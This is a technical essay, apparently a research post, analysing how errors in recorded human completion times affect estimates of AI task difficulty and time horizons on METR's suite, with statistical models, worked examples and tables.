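The error in binned times is closer to Berkson error. When an analyst assigns two hours to every SWE-bench Verified issue marked as one to four hours, the true times scatter around that value. If the true times are evenly spread on the log scale, their standard deviation on that scale is 0.40. Treating the error as Berkson works only if the assigned value is the true average for the bin. In the shortest bin, the assigned value is far too low for newcomers to the code, as the contractors' times showed. Annotators can also put an issue in the wrong bin, which adds classical error.

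The error in expert estimates could be either classical or Berkson. Barry models the estimates as the true length multiplied by random noise, which is classical error. But a careful expert who is unsure about a task may guess close to the typical length for similar tasks, and such guesses vary less than the true lengths do. If the tasks that experts estimate at eight hours take eight hours on average, and the same holds for every other estimate, the error is Berkson.

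The distinction between classical and Berkson error matters for Barry's claim that most of the longest recorded lengths are too long. Suppose the true lengths of a group of tasks average four hours, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, and the estimates have classical errors with a standard deviation of 1.05 on the same scale. A task estimated at 16 hours would then have an expected true length of about 7.7 hours, converted back from the log scale. With Berkson error, the expected true length would be 16 hours, and the claim would fail for tasks with estimated lengths.

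METR could test this on the tasks that have both an expert estimate and a later baseline, by regressing the log of the baseline time on the log of the estimate. A slope of 1 would point to Berkson error, and a slope well below 1 to classical error. Noise in the baselines would not bias the slope, because baseline time is the outcome and not the predictor. Barry's figure of 1.05 can't distinguish the two kinds of error, because it describes the size of the gap between estimates and true lengths, which could be the same under both.

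Zhao (2026) provides some indirect evidence in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* by comparing the chance that an AI system succeeds on one run of a task with the chance that it succeeds on two. In Zhao's model, the curve for two successes has the same shape as the curve for one but is shifted towards shorter tasks. Classical error makes the distance between the curves look larger by a factor of 1/r, while Berkson error leaves it unchanged.

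In METR's current suite, the median distance is 0.78 doublings of task length for tasks with baselines and 0.98 for tasks with estimated lengths. Classical error in the estimates would make the second figure larger. But Zhao could analyse 20 AI systems on the baselined tasks and only 13 on the others, and the two sets contain different kinds of task. He lists measurement error and the mix of tasks as possible explanations but doesn't choose between them.

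A suite can contain both kinds of error at once. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a study of radon exposure in which some people had noisy individual measurements and the rest were assigned the average for their area. METR's suite is similar if its expert estimates are well calibrated. A single value of r would then misrepresent the suite, because only the errors in the baselined task lengths flatten the line.

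### Unequal and shared errors

When errors differ in size, the naive residual spread is wider among the badly measured tasks. If b = 1, the genuine standard deviation is 0.5, and the suite is wide enough for r to be close to 1, the multiplier would be about 1.9 for tasks with four baselines and 3.2 for tasks with an expert estimate. Since most of the longest tasks have estimates, an analyst could easily conclude that difficulty varies more among long tasks than among short ones, even if the genuine variation is the same at every length.

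Nguyen and Fithian let the residual spread in their model vary with recorded task length and assume that the human times are well measured. Their model can describe a spread that widens on long tasks, but it can't show whether the widening comes from real differences in difficulty or from errors in the human times.

Systematic errors are less predictable than random ones. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* warns that an error that depends on the true value can bias a slope in either direction. For example, suppose two tasks take 5 and 10 minutes of work, plus 5 minutes each to read. Their recorded times are 10 and 15 minutes, so a twofold difference in work becomes a 1.5-fold difference in recorded time. If the intended length is the working time alone, the fitted slope between the two tasks is 1.7 times too steep.

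Length errors can also be correlated with AI performance. A researcher who knows that AI systems fail on a task might guess a longer human time for it, and u and ε would then be positively correlated. The line would become steeper and the residual smaller, because the recorded length would already include some of the task's unusual difficulty. Real differences in task difficulty would therefore look smaller than they are.

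Errors shared by a whole family of tasks cause a different problem. If a researcher estimates the lengths of a family of puzzles from one baseline that was twice as fast as typical, all the puzzles look as hard as tasks at least twice as long. In a model with a term for each family, that family's term would include the apparent extra difficulty, and the analyst might conclude that AI systems are bad at that kind of puzzle. Adding more puzzles with lengths based on the same baseline would make this mistaken conclusion look more certain. Radiation researchers separate shared errors from independent ones for similar reasons, as in *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses*.

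Family terms can also worsen the attenuation. Carroll and Ruppert show that when a regression includes a second predictor correlated with the noisy one, the relevant reliability depends only on the variation in the noisy predictor that the second leaves unexplained. If an analyst gives every family its own intercept, the slope is estimated only from length differences within families. If those differences span only a factor of four, a suite with an overall reliability of 0.94 would behave like the suite in the bottom row of the range table. Nguyen and Fithian model family effects as random draws from a common distribution, so comparisons between families also contribute to the slope estimate, and the added attenuation should be smaller.

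Length error also biases the coefficient on the second predictor. Suppose the machine learning tasks in a suite typically take four times as long as the others, but are no harder for AI systems than other tasks of the same true length. An analyst adds a term for machine learning, and the reliability of measured length after allowing for that term is 0.8. The term's coefficient will then include a fifth of the effect of the extra length, or 0.2 × ln 4 = 0.28 when b = 1. Dividing by the fitted slope of 0.8 gives 0.35, so machine learning tasks look as hard as other tasks 1.4 times as long. Any trait that goes with longer tasks, such as vague instructions or a large codebase, could seem to cause difficulty in this way.

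### Curved relationships

Classical error in task length reduces estimated curvature more than estimated slope. If difficulty depends on both t and t², and the lengths and errors are normally distributed, the coefficient on the squared term is multiplied by r², where r is the reliability. *Classical Measurement Error in Quadratic Models* (2019) credits this result to the economists Griliches and Ringstad. A reliability of 0.9 leaves 81% of the curvature, and a reliability of 0.5 leaves 25%. Berkson error does not shrink the squared term, but it rounds off sharp corners in the difficulty curve, because tasks with the same recorded length can have true lengths on both sides of a corner.

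The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in Nguyen and Fithian's curve may therefore have sharper edges than their fit shows. Length error could also have helped create the flat stretch. If timing error scatters tasks of nearly equal true length across that range, recorded length will only weakly predict their difficulty.

The number of baselines per task limits how much of the flatness random error could explain. Recorded lengths spread evenly on the log scale from 2 to 30 minutes have a variance of 0.61, the same as the error variance of a single baseline. In the extreme case where these tasks form a separate cluster with one baseline each, error could account for all of the variation in recorded length and flatten the line completely. With three baselines per task, the error variance is 0.20 and the line would keep about two thirds of its slope. HCAST tasks with measured times averaged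 between three and four successful baselines in the original suite, so random error probably explains only part of the flat stretch.

If the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is mostly real, it gives an unusually direct view of genuine differences in task difficulty. Length error enters the residual through b², and b is close to zero there, so recording a 6-minute task as 15 minutes would barely change its predicted difficulty. Most of the scatter in difficulty within the stretch would have to come from something other than the human times, except near the edges, where some tasks' true lengths may lie outside it.

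## How much tasks of the same recorded length differ for AI systems

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss gives the most direct estimate of the residual. He puts the standard deviation of residual difficulty in METR's current suite at 1.51, which he converts to an equivalent-time multiplier of about 4.7. Together these imply a slope close to 1. A one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than expected is then as hard as a typical task of 4 hours 42 minutes, and one that is one standard deviation easier is as hard as a typical task of 13 minutes. At two standard deviations the multiplier is about 22, so the equivalent lengths are 22 hours and just under 3 minutes.

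Moss treated the human times as exact, so this residual spread includes any error in them. It is wider than the spread in Barry's own model. In a reply to the post, Barry suspected that this was because Moss had pooled the tasks with measured times and the tasks with noisier expert estimates.

Moss's other modelling choices probably matter less. He tried four shapes for the growth of AI ability over time, and all four fit the data about equally well. AI coding assistants chose the model's prior assumptions, and he didn't test alternatives, but data from more than 200 tasks should outweigh those assumptions when estimating the spread.

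The very short tasks are a bigger concern. Moss's residuals include a cluster of them that are much easier than the line predicts, and he thinks a human completion time of a second or two carries almost no information about difficulty. These tasks widen the spread, which readers will mostly want to apply to tasks lasting hours.

### A model in which the spread can change with length

Nguyen and Fithian let the spread vary along the scale. Their main model, which they call Model 2, covers 26 AI systems and all 228 tasks. Its first part gives the chance that a system succeeds on a single run:

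probability of success = logistic(α − β × θ)

Here α is the system's ability and θ is the task's latent difficulty. The slope β is the same for every system and every task, so all tasks have equal discrimination, whereas Moss lets discrimination differ from task to task. The second part divides difficulty into three pieces:

θ = f(log₂ time) + family effect + task effect

The function f is a smooth curve that can rise or level off but never fall. Since latent difficulty has no natural unit, Nguyen and Fithian fix the curve's values at the shortest and longest tasks. All tasks in a family share one family effect, and each task also has its own effect. Both effects are normally distributed with mean zero. The variance of the family effect depends on the average length of its tasks, and the variance of the task effect depends on the length of the task. For a new task from a new family, the variance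 in difficulty at a given length is the sum of these two variances. Because this sum depends on length, there is no single number to compare with Moss's 1.51.

The third part deals with repeated runs. A system may be better or worse at a particular task than its general ability and the task's general difficulty predict. Nguyen and Fithian therefore let the system's chance of success on each task vary around the value from the formula, following a beta distribution. The parameter ρ controls how much it varies and equals the correlation between two runs by the same system on the same task. For example, if the formula gives a 50% chance and the system makes six runs, all six have the same outcome 3% of the time if the runs are independent and 45% of the time if ρ is 0.5.

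Repeated runs on the same task in METR's data agree far more often than length alone would predict, so a model of the data needs a term like ρ. With ρ included, the model no longer treats eight identical failures as eight separate pieces of evidence. The extra agreement doesn't prove that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, though, because errors in the recorded lengths can also produce it. If a task recorded at one hour really takes eight, a system with a one-hour horizon will tend to fail every run, while a formula based on the recorded time predicts a mix of successes and failures.

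Nguyen and Fithian fit the model by estimating each task's difficulty from the AI results and the current curve, refitting the curve and the variances to those difficulties, and repeating the two steps. They assume the human times are well measured, so the task and family effects also include any error in the task lengths.

### What the cross-validation can and can't establish

Nguyen and Fithian compared their Model 2 with a baseline in which difficulty rises linearly with log time and all systems share one slope. They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of the groups and scored its predictions on the fifth. Holding out whole families prevents a model from predicting results on a task well merely because it was fitted to results on a variant of that task. Model 2 did better than the baseline under all 12 combinations of four scoring rules and three ways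 of weighting the tasks.

A simpler version, Model 1, also improved on the baseline. It has the curve but no family or task effects, so the curve is enough to produce a gain. Much of the improvement came from six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the curve departs most from a straight line. For the strongest systems, the two new models and the baseline give nearly the same predictions.

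These scores depend only on the average success rate that a model predicts at each recorded length, so they can't test whether the spread around that average is real. They also can't show that the curve has the right shape in true length, because the held-out tasks have the same kind of timing error as the tasks used for fitting. If error has flattened part of the curve, the flattened curve will predict held-out results better than the correct curve would.

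Nguyen and Fithian's curve has a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Random error in the baselines could account for some of the flatness, but probably not all of it.

Reading time is another possible source of error. A fixed overhead makes the curve steeper, but an overhead that differs between tasks would flatten it. Timing more people would not remove this error, since everyone reads the same instructions. If the share of recorded time spent working rather than reading varied evenly on the log scale from a quarter to three quarters, the added variance would be about 0.10, compared with 0.61 for recorded lengths spread evenly over the stretch, and the slope would fall by about a sixth. Nguyen and Fithian have not tested whether either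 kind of error contributes. Refitting the curve using only tasks with several successful baselines and short instructions would be one way to test this.

### When the line is the wrong shape

If the flat stretch is real, an analyst who fits a straight line will mistake it for residual difficulty. Suppose that all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are equally hard, and that a line with a slope of 1 passes through the middle of the stretch. The line gives the right difficulty at about 8 minutes. A 2-minute task then appears almost four times harder than its length predicts, and a 30-minute task appears easier by the same factor. The residuals across the stretch have a standard deviation of 0.78, even though the tasks are all equally hard.

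The effect on a whole suite is modest. If a third of the tasks fell in such a stretch, the wrong shape would add about 0.2 to the residual variance, which is less than a tenth of Moss's 2.28 (1.51²). Moss saw little curvature in his residuals and thought a straight line was adequate.

This kind of misfit comes from the choice of curve, not from errors in the recorded lengths or real differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Fitting a better curve removes it without timing more people. It also makes results for tasks of the same length deviate from the curve in the same direction, so a plot of the residuals against length will usually reveal it.

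### Strong and weak links between time and difficulty

The R² of 0.81 that Liu and colleagues found on METR's older suite and the multiplier of 4.7 are close results, although the R² seems to describe a much tighter relationship. Liu and colleagues used difficulty to predict log human time, which is the reverse of Moss's regression. Reversing a regression changes the leftover spread but not R².

In the earlier example, where the natural logs of the task times have a standard deviation of 3, the leftover standard deviation in human time was 1.3. When length is used to predict difficulty instead, the equivalent figure is 3 × √(0.19/0.81) = 1.45, which gives a multiplier of 4.3. Moss's multiplier is 4.7, but the difference is not surprising because Moss used a newer suite and a different model.

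Reversing the regression also makes human time the outcome, so noise in human time no longer flattens the line. Noise in the difficulty estimates would flatten it, but these estimates seem fairly stable. When Liu and colleagues deleted half of the AI results and refitted the model, the new estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the originals. However, they regard the estimates for tasks that no system solves as unreliable.

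Liu and colleagues built their method to supply human times for benchmarks that lack them. Those times can't be used to measure the residual differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, because the method predicts each time from the task's difficulty. Two tasks with the same predicted time are therefore equally hard by construction.

The link looks weaker outside METR's suite. On Cybench, a set of security-contest problems, Liu and colleagues' predictions had an R² of only 0.45 with the time the first team took to solve each problem, although 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two. Both can be true if the problems have fairly similar solve times, because a narrow range lowers R² even when the errors are small. The comparison also leaves out every problem that no AI system solved.

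Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, used results for 497 AI configurations on 17 benchmarks to estimate a latent difficulty for each task. For the 1,676 tasks with human times, they used that difficulty to predict the log of the median time. The rank correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.42. If the ordinary correlation is similar, difficulty accounts for about 18% of the variance in log time.

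Krsteski and Meyer's predictions missed by 0.86 log units on average, a factor of 2.4 if the logs are natural. If the errors are also normally distributed, their standard deviation is 1.07, somewhat smaller than the 1.3 in the METR example. The correlation would then be low mainly because human times vary less across these tasks than in the METR example, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 instead of 3. A lower correlation on one benchmark than on another therefore doesn't show that tasks of equal length differ more on the first.

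### Ordinary work tasks

The weakest link between task length and AI success comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of office and professional work. It drew more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation involves, and a language model wrote short, self-contained examples of them. Then 41 language models tried to complete the examples. People with experience in the occupation rated each answer and reported how long the task would take. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

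The overall success rate was 60%, and it barely depended on task length. A tenfold increase in reported duration lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, a tenfold increase lowered the log-odds by 1.08.

| Tasks | Source of the human times | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| METR's older suite (Liu and colleagues) | Timed attempts and some expert estimates | R² = 0.81 |
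| Cybench problems that AI systems solved (Liu and colleagues) | First team to solve the problem in a contest | R² = 0.45 |
| 1,676 tasks from several benchmarks (Krsteski and Meyer) | Median human completion times | Rank correlation 0.42 |
| 12,078 examples of work tasks (Mertens and colleagues) | One worker's report | Log-odds fall by 0.27 per tenfold increase, against 1.08 in METR's data |

Error in the reported durations would flatten the slope, and Mertens and colleagues tested whether it could explain the gap. They started with a true slope of −1.08 and added increasing noise to the durations until the fitted slope flattened to −0.27. This required a median error of a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

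The test by Mertens and colleagues probably overestimates the error needed to cut the slope to a quarter, because it adds noise to durations that already contain some. A tenth of the reported durations are below half an hour and a tenth are above 25 hours. If the natural logs of the durations are roughly normally distributed, their variance is about 2.3. Cutting the slope to a quarter requires a reliability of 0.25. If all of the 2.3 were variance in true length, the error variance would have to be three times as large, about 7, and the median error would be about a factor of 6. This is close to the factor of 5.5 that Mertens and colleagues report.

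But the 2.3 is the variance of the durations workers reported, which includes their errors. With a reliability of 0.25, three quarters of that variance is error, so the error variance is about 1.75 and the median error is a factor of 2.4. Barry's standard deviation for METR's expert estimates, 1.05, corresponds to a median error of a factor of 2.0. A single worker's report, usually given after reading five AI answers, could well be a little less accurate than those estimates.

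Some of the longest durations also seem too long for the tasks. The descriptions were about 150 words long, and the AI systems could use at most 700 words to answer, yet some workers reported durations of more than a week. They may have reported the time for the whole job that the example came from.

Adding a separate term for each occupation flattened the slope further, from −0.24 to −0.17 in models that also adjusted for the raters' demographics. Measurement error would produce this pattern, because true lengths differ less within an occupation and the error therefore attenuates the slope more. The slope would also flatten if occupations with longer tasks were harder for AI systems for reasons other than length.

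Rating errors also matter, because random noise in a pass-or-fail outcome flattens a success curve, unlike random noise in a continuous outcome. If raters misjudged one answer in five at random, the difference in success rates between short and long tasks would shrink by 40%.

Mertens and colleagues instead favour the explanation that METR's tasks are more deterministic than ordinary work and cover a narrower set of skills. Their results by occupation suggest that subject matter is not the main cause, since the slope for computer and mathematical jobs, the field closest to METR's, was −0.29, almost the same as the overall slope. The difference between the two studies' results seems to come from how they built, timed or scored the tasks. The flat slope is therefore weak evidence that length matters little in ordinary work.

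### Differences that timing error can't easily explain

Some differences between kinds of task are too large to be explained by errors in the recorded human times. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that in early 2025, the best systems' 50% horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its visual interface than for software and reasoning problems. Timing errors could produce a gap of that size only if the human times for a whole benchmark were wrong by a factor of 40 or more in the same direction.

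The exact ratio is uncertain because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, one of the benchmarks behind the comparison, and so assumed that success falls with task length as fast as it does on METR's own tasks. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests that much of the gap came from one narrow weakness. The difference in difficulty is still real, but better tools might quickly remove it.

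Success rates in Mertens and colleagues' survey also differed between fields. AI answers succeeded 69% of the time on installation and repair tasks and 50% of the time on legal ones, a gap of 0.81 in log-odds. The legal tasks were about twice as long on average, but even at the steep slope from METR's data, that would account for only 0.32 of the gap. However, the survey can't rule out that lawyers are stricter raters than mechanics.

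METR's suite contains only software and research tasks, so differences between fields are weak evidence of how much tasks within the suite differ. Kwa and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They rated the messiness of METR's longer tasks using 16 properties that tend to make real work messy, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. Relative to what task length predicted, AI systems' success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional property. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variance in the differences between actual and predicted success rates.

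On METR's tasks, doubling the length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6 on average. One more messy property, which lowers the success rate from 50% to 42%, therefore has the same effect as making the task about 1.45 times as long. Four more have the same effect as making it over four times as long.

Timing error could explain some of this. People probably fail messy tasks more often, and METR leaves failed attempts out of its human times, so the recorded lengths of messy tasks may be too short. To explain the whole effect, recorded lengths would have to be too short by another factor of 1.45 for each messy property a task has. METR could check this by comparing how often people failed at messy and tidy tasks of similar length.

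Errors in recorded task length don't affect comparisons between AI systems on the same task, because the task's true and recorded lengths are the same for every system. If one system is better at the first of two tasks and another is better at the second, no correction to the human times can explain the reversal. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, is unusually strong on optimisation tasks relative to its results on the rest of METR's suite. This shows that tasks call on different skills, which recorded time can't capture.

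However, a strength that only one system has is separate from the residual in θ, because θ describes how hard a task is for AI systems in general. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, such a strength would mostly raise ρ, the agreement between repeated runs. If later systems shared the strength, optimisation tasks would become easier for AI systems as a group, and difficulties estimated from older systems would become outdated.

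### Omitted task features

Messiness is one feature that affects difficulty but does not appear in the regression. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks have a feature that makes them as hard as tasks four times as long. A regression on length alone will fit a line midway between the two groups. Every task then lies half of ln 4, or 0.69, above or below the line, so this feature alone produces an equivalent-time multiplier of 2.

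Adding a task feature such as messiness or subject matter to the model removes the part of the residual that the feature explains. That part still counts as real variation in difficulty among tasks of the same recorded length. A study that adjusts for such features will report a smaller residual than one that doesn't, and the two figures are not comparable.

If the feature is more common in long tasks, part of its effect goes into the slope, making the slope steeper than length alone would and the residual smaller. METR suspects this happens on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems where length strongly predicts AI success. The hard problems there probably differ from the easy ones in more than the time they take.

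If a benchmark replaces human time with a loosely related quantity, most of the variation in AI success that this quantity doesn't explain would reflect the choice of measure. METR points out that video length, for example, is a poor measure of how long a question about the video takes, because a person with a video player can skip to the relevant part. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length.

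Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict difficulty from the tasks' descriptions, before running any of the AI systems being tested. They combined several kinds of information, including how uncertain small language models were about each next word in a written attempt to reason through the task. For tasks from familiar benchmarks, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the difficulties estimated from AI results, compared with 0.09 for text length alone. For benchmarks left out of the fitting, the correlation fell to 0.22. Some of what makes a task hard can therefore be predicted before testing. But Krsteski and Meyer did not hold human time fixed, so the predictions may partly reflect how long the tasks take people.

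Gaps between predicted and actual difficulty can also point to defects in a benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer looked at two SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had discussed in an audit, which found serious problems with the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 frequently failed tasks. One task lacked information needed to solve it. AI systems solved it 9% of the time, and it was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted. OpenAI had discussed the other as a possible case of contamination, meaning that AI systems may have seen the solution in training. They solved it 72% of the time, and it was 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted. Both differences were in the expected direction, but two hand-picked cases can't show how reliable the method is.

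Defects like these change how often AI systems succeed, so they count as genuine heterogeneity even though they are unrelated to ability. They may also occur in tasks whose recorded lengths are wrong. People will also fail a task with missing information or a broken scoring program, so its recorded length will be an expert estimate. Some of the tasks with the least reliable human times could therefore also be among the hardest for their true length.

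## When the two can be separated, with a worked split of the variance

The natural log of Moss's multiplier of 4.7 is 1.55, and squaring it gives a log variance of about 2.4. You can't tell from the AI results alone how much of that variance comes from real differences in task difficulty and how much from errors in measuring task length, because an AI system's chance of solving a task doesn't depend on whether someone timed the task correctly.

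### What the AI results can determine

Suppose an analyst has one recorded length and one difficulty for each task, and everything is normally distributed. Five numbers then summarise the data completely: two averages, two variances and a covariance. The model has six unknowns, namely the average and variance of true length, the intercept a, the slope b, σ² and ω². The analyst can therefore choose any value for ω² within limits and adjust the other five unknowns to fit the data equally well.

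The table shows this for a suite like METR's. The natural logs of the recorded lengths have a standard deviation of 3, as in the earlier examples, and difficulty is scaled so that the naive slope is 1. The naive multiplier is 4.7 in every row.

| Length error variance (ω²) | 80% of recorded times are within this factor of the true time | True slope (b) | Multiplier from genuine heterogeneity alone |
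|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (exact) | 1.00 | 4.7 |
| 0.45 | 2.4 | 1.05 | 3.7 |
| 1.10 | 3.8 | 1.14 | 2.6 |
| 1.70 | 5.3 | 1.23 | 1.6 |
| 1.89 | 5.8 | 1.27 | 1.0 |

All five rows predict the same data. In the top row, the human times are perfect and tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. In the bottom row, tasks of equal true length are equally hard, and the whole residual comes from errors in the human times.

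More AI runs make the estimate of each task's difficulty more precise but don't change the task's recorded length. More tasks make the five summary numbers more precise but don't add any others. *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) uses a straight line between two noisy variables as its opening example of an identification problem. The question in such a problem is whether knowing the exact distribution of the data would be enough to determine the answer, so sample size is irrelevant.

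An analyst can still fit a model that includes length error, but the results will mostly reflect the assumptions. In the discussion under *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss writes that it would be possible to add noisy human times to his model using the public data, but that with one data point per task the results would be "very prior-driven".

### The exception for lengths that are not normal

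Reiersol (1950), in *Identifiability of a Linear Relation between Variables Which Are Subject to Error*, worked out the exact conditions under which the data do determine the line. Koopmans and Reiersol prove one useful case. If the errors are normal and the true lengths are not, the slope can usually be recovered from averages of third or higher order. Write x̃ and θ̃ for a task's recorded length and difficulty minus their averages over the suite. Then

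b = average of (x̃ × θ̃²) / average of (x̃² × θ̃)

Errors that are independent of true length and of each other drop out of both averages. The numerator is then b² times the skewness of the true lengths and the denominator is b times the same skewness, so their ratio is b. Dividing the naive slope by b gives the reliability, from which ω² follows. *Higher Moment Estimators for Linear Regression Models With Errors in the Variables* develops estimators of this kind, which need no outside information about the size of the errors.

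The formula is fragile even though METR's task lengths are far from normal, as the exception requires (66 of the 228 tasks last 30 seconds or less). It relies on small features of the data that can easily have other causes. It also requires the size of the errors to be unrelated to length, but in METR's suite the expert estimates are concentrated among the long tasks. If the true lengths are nearly symmetric, both averages are close to zero and their ratio is mostly noise.

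The formula also requires a straight-line relationship between length and difficulty. Suppose the recorded lengths contain no error and are moderately skewed (a skewness of 0.5), with a standard deviation of 3, and that difficulty curves upwards, so that one standard deviation from the centre it is 0.18 above a straight line. The formula would then give an error variance of around 1.5, which is larger than Barry's figure for expert estimates, even though the true value is zero. Nguyen and Fithian's curve bends more sharply than the one in this example.

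Koopmans and Reiersol think a model's assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the subject, and they warn against choosing assumptions because they make the quantity of interest identifiable. Nobody has prior knowledge of the third-order behaviour of task lengths that would justify using this formula on METR's data.

### Bounds from regressing each way

An analyst who can't determine the slope can still bound it. Regressing difficulty on recorded length gives a slope that is too flat if the lengths contain error. Regressing recorded length on difficulty and inverting the line gives a slope that is too steep, because this treats all the scatter as length error. Erickson (1993), in *Restricting Regression Slopes in the Errors-in-Variables Model by Bounding the Error Correlation*, credits Gini with showing in 1921 that the true slope lies between these two slopes.

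The steeper slope equals the flatter one divided by R². In the example suite, R² is 9/11.4, or 0.79, so the true slope is between 1 and 1.27. Erickson says researchers rarely use these bounds because they are often too wide. In his example, the correlation is 0.1 and the slope could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10. METR's task lengths vary widely, so the correlation is high and the interval is narrow.

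Unfortunately, the bounds on the slope barely constrain the amount of genuine heterogeneity. It could account for anything from all of the residual, if the slope is at the flat end, to none of it, if the slope is at the steep end. The multiplier is 4.7 in the first case and 1 in the second, as shown in the top and bottom rows of the table.

*Consistent Sets of Estimates for Regressions with Errors in All Variables* (Leamer and Klepper, 1984) extends the bounds to regressions with several noisy predictors, such as length and a messiness rating. The true coefficients lie within the region spanned by all possible regressions if those regressions agree on the sign of every coefficient. If they disagree, there are no bounds. Leamer and Klepper also show that prior information about how serious the errors are can then supply bounds.

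If METR's recorded lengths are on average at least as accurate as expert estimates, then ω² is at most 1.10 and the multiplier from genuine heterogeneity is at least 2.6.

All of this assumes that length error is unrelated to a task's unusual difficulty, which may not be true of expert estimates. Erickson notes that no bounds exist if the correlation between the two is unlimited, and he shows how to restore them by assuming a maximum correlation. With his formula, allowing a correlation of up to 0.5 widens the interval for the example suite only slightly, from 1–1.27 to 0.98–1.29.

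Liu and colleagues have already run one of the two regressions, predicting log human time from difficulty. Their regression line can't be paired with Moss's because it comes from an older suite and uses a different difficulty scale. Running both regressions on one set of difficulties would take a few minutes.

### How astronomers separate error from real scatter

Astronomers face the same problem when they fit lines relating properties of stars, galaxies and other objects. The objects scatter around the line by more than measurement error can explain, and astronomers call the excess *intrinsic scatter*. Kelly (2007), in *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data*, attributes it to physical differences between objects that the variables in the regression don't capture. For example, clusters with the same number of galaxies differ in mass. Intrinsic scatter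 corresponds to real differences in difficulty between tasks.

Kelly gives a formula for the case where the true values of the predictor are spread very widely. In the notation used here, the variance of a point around the line is

σ² + ν² + b² × ω²

where ν² is the variance of the measurement error in the outcome. The formula contains the three terms only as a sum, so a good fit can't say how large each one is.

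Astronomers can usually separate measurement error from intrinsic scatter because they know roughly how accurate their instruments are. *Linear Regression for Astronomical Data with Measurement Errors and Intrinsic Scatter* and Kelly both take the size of each object's measurement errors as given. Kelly describes a common procedure that increases the assumed intrinsic scatter until it and the known errors together account for the observed deviations. In his simulations, his more elaborate method gave useful estimates even when measurement error was larger than the intrinsic scatter.

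However, the intrinsic scatter includes all the variation that known errors don't explain, so it also includes the effects of errors nobody has noticed. *Measurement errors and scaling relations in astrophysics* (Andreon and Hurn, 2012) gives an example in which researchers measured a single quasar repeatedly to test whether a physical constant changes over time. The measurements varied by more than their stated errors. Differences between objects couldn't explain the extra scatter because there was only one object, so it had to come from an unidentified source of error. METR's residual could include something similar, such as the bias from leaving out failed attempts.

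### What would separate them for task lengths

Timing the same task more than once is the most direct equivalent of testing an instrument. Suppose two people finish a task in 30 minutes and 2 hours. The task's true length is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract the natural logs of their times, leaving a difference of 1.39. Half the square of that difference, 0.96, estimates the error variance of a single timing. One pair gives a very rough estimate, but averaging over 50 tasks, each timed twice, would reduce the standard error to about 20% of the estimate.

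Barry's analysis for METR relies on repeats like these for its figure of 0.78. Outsiders can't check that figure, because METR's public data give only the average time for each task. Repeats also don't reveal any error that everyone shares, such as time spent reading the instructions.

An analyst can measure the error in expert estimates using tasks that also have a baseline. Part of the variance in the differences between estimates and baselines comes from the baselines, so the analyst calculates that part from repeated timings and subtracts it.

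A second measure of length, z, can also help if its errors are unrelated to those in the recorded length. The true slope is then

b = covariance of z and θ / covariance of z and x

The second measure, z, doesn't have to be in hours or even be very accurate. If its covariance is 8.4 with difficulty and 8.0 with recorded length, the slope is 1.05, as in the second row of the table. However, z must be related to difficulty only through true length. A language model's guess at the human time would be easy to collect for every task, but the model may well give longer guesses for tasks that look hard to it, which would make the slope wrong. An estimate from an engineer who has never seen any AI results would be safer.

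### A budget for estimated difficulties

Sampling error is a further complication, because the difficulties come from a limited number of AI attempts. Using ν² for that sampling error, the variance of the estimated difficulties across a suite has four parts:

variance of estimated θ = r × b² × Var(t) + σ² + r × b² × ω² + ν²

| Part | Source | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| r × b² × Var(t) | Differences in length that the recorded times capture | A narrower range of tasks |
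| σ² | Genuine heterogeneity | Nothing, unless the tasks change |
| r × b² × ω² | Length error | More or better human timings |
| ν² | Sampling error in the difficulties | More AI systems and attempts |

For a task in the middle of the range, ν² is modest. Suppose a system with a logistic slope of 0.8 makes eight independent attempts at a task, each with about a 50% chance of success. The estimated difficulty then has a standard error of 0.88 on the log-time scale, or a variance of 0.78. Five such systems would reduce the variance to 0.16. In practice, repeated attempts by one system agree too often to count as independent, so testing a new system adds more information than extra attempts by a system already tested.

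Sampling error is much larger for tasks that all systems solve or all systems fail. Suppose the strongest system tested has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.8, and it fails a task on all eight attempts.

| The task is as hard as a typical task of | Chance of eight failures |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.4% |
| 20 hours | 31% |
| 200 hours | 82% |

The failures show that the task is harder than a typical two-hour one, but they hardly distinguish 20 hours from 200. Similarly, when every system solves a task, as happens with many of the shortest ones, the results hardly show how easy it is.

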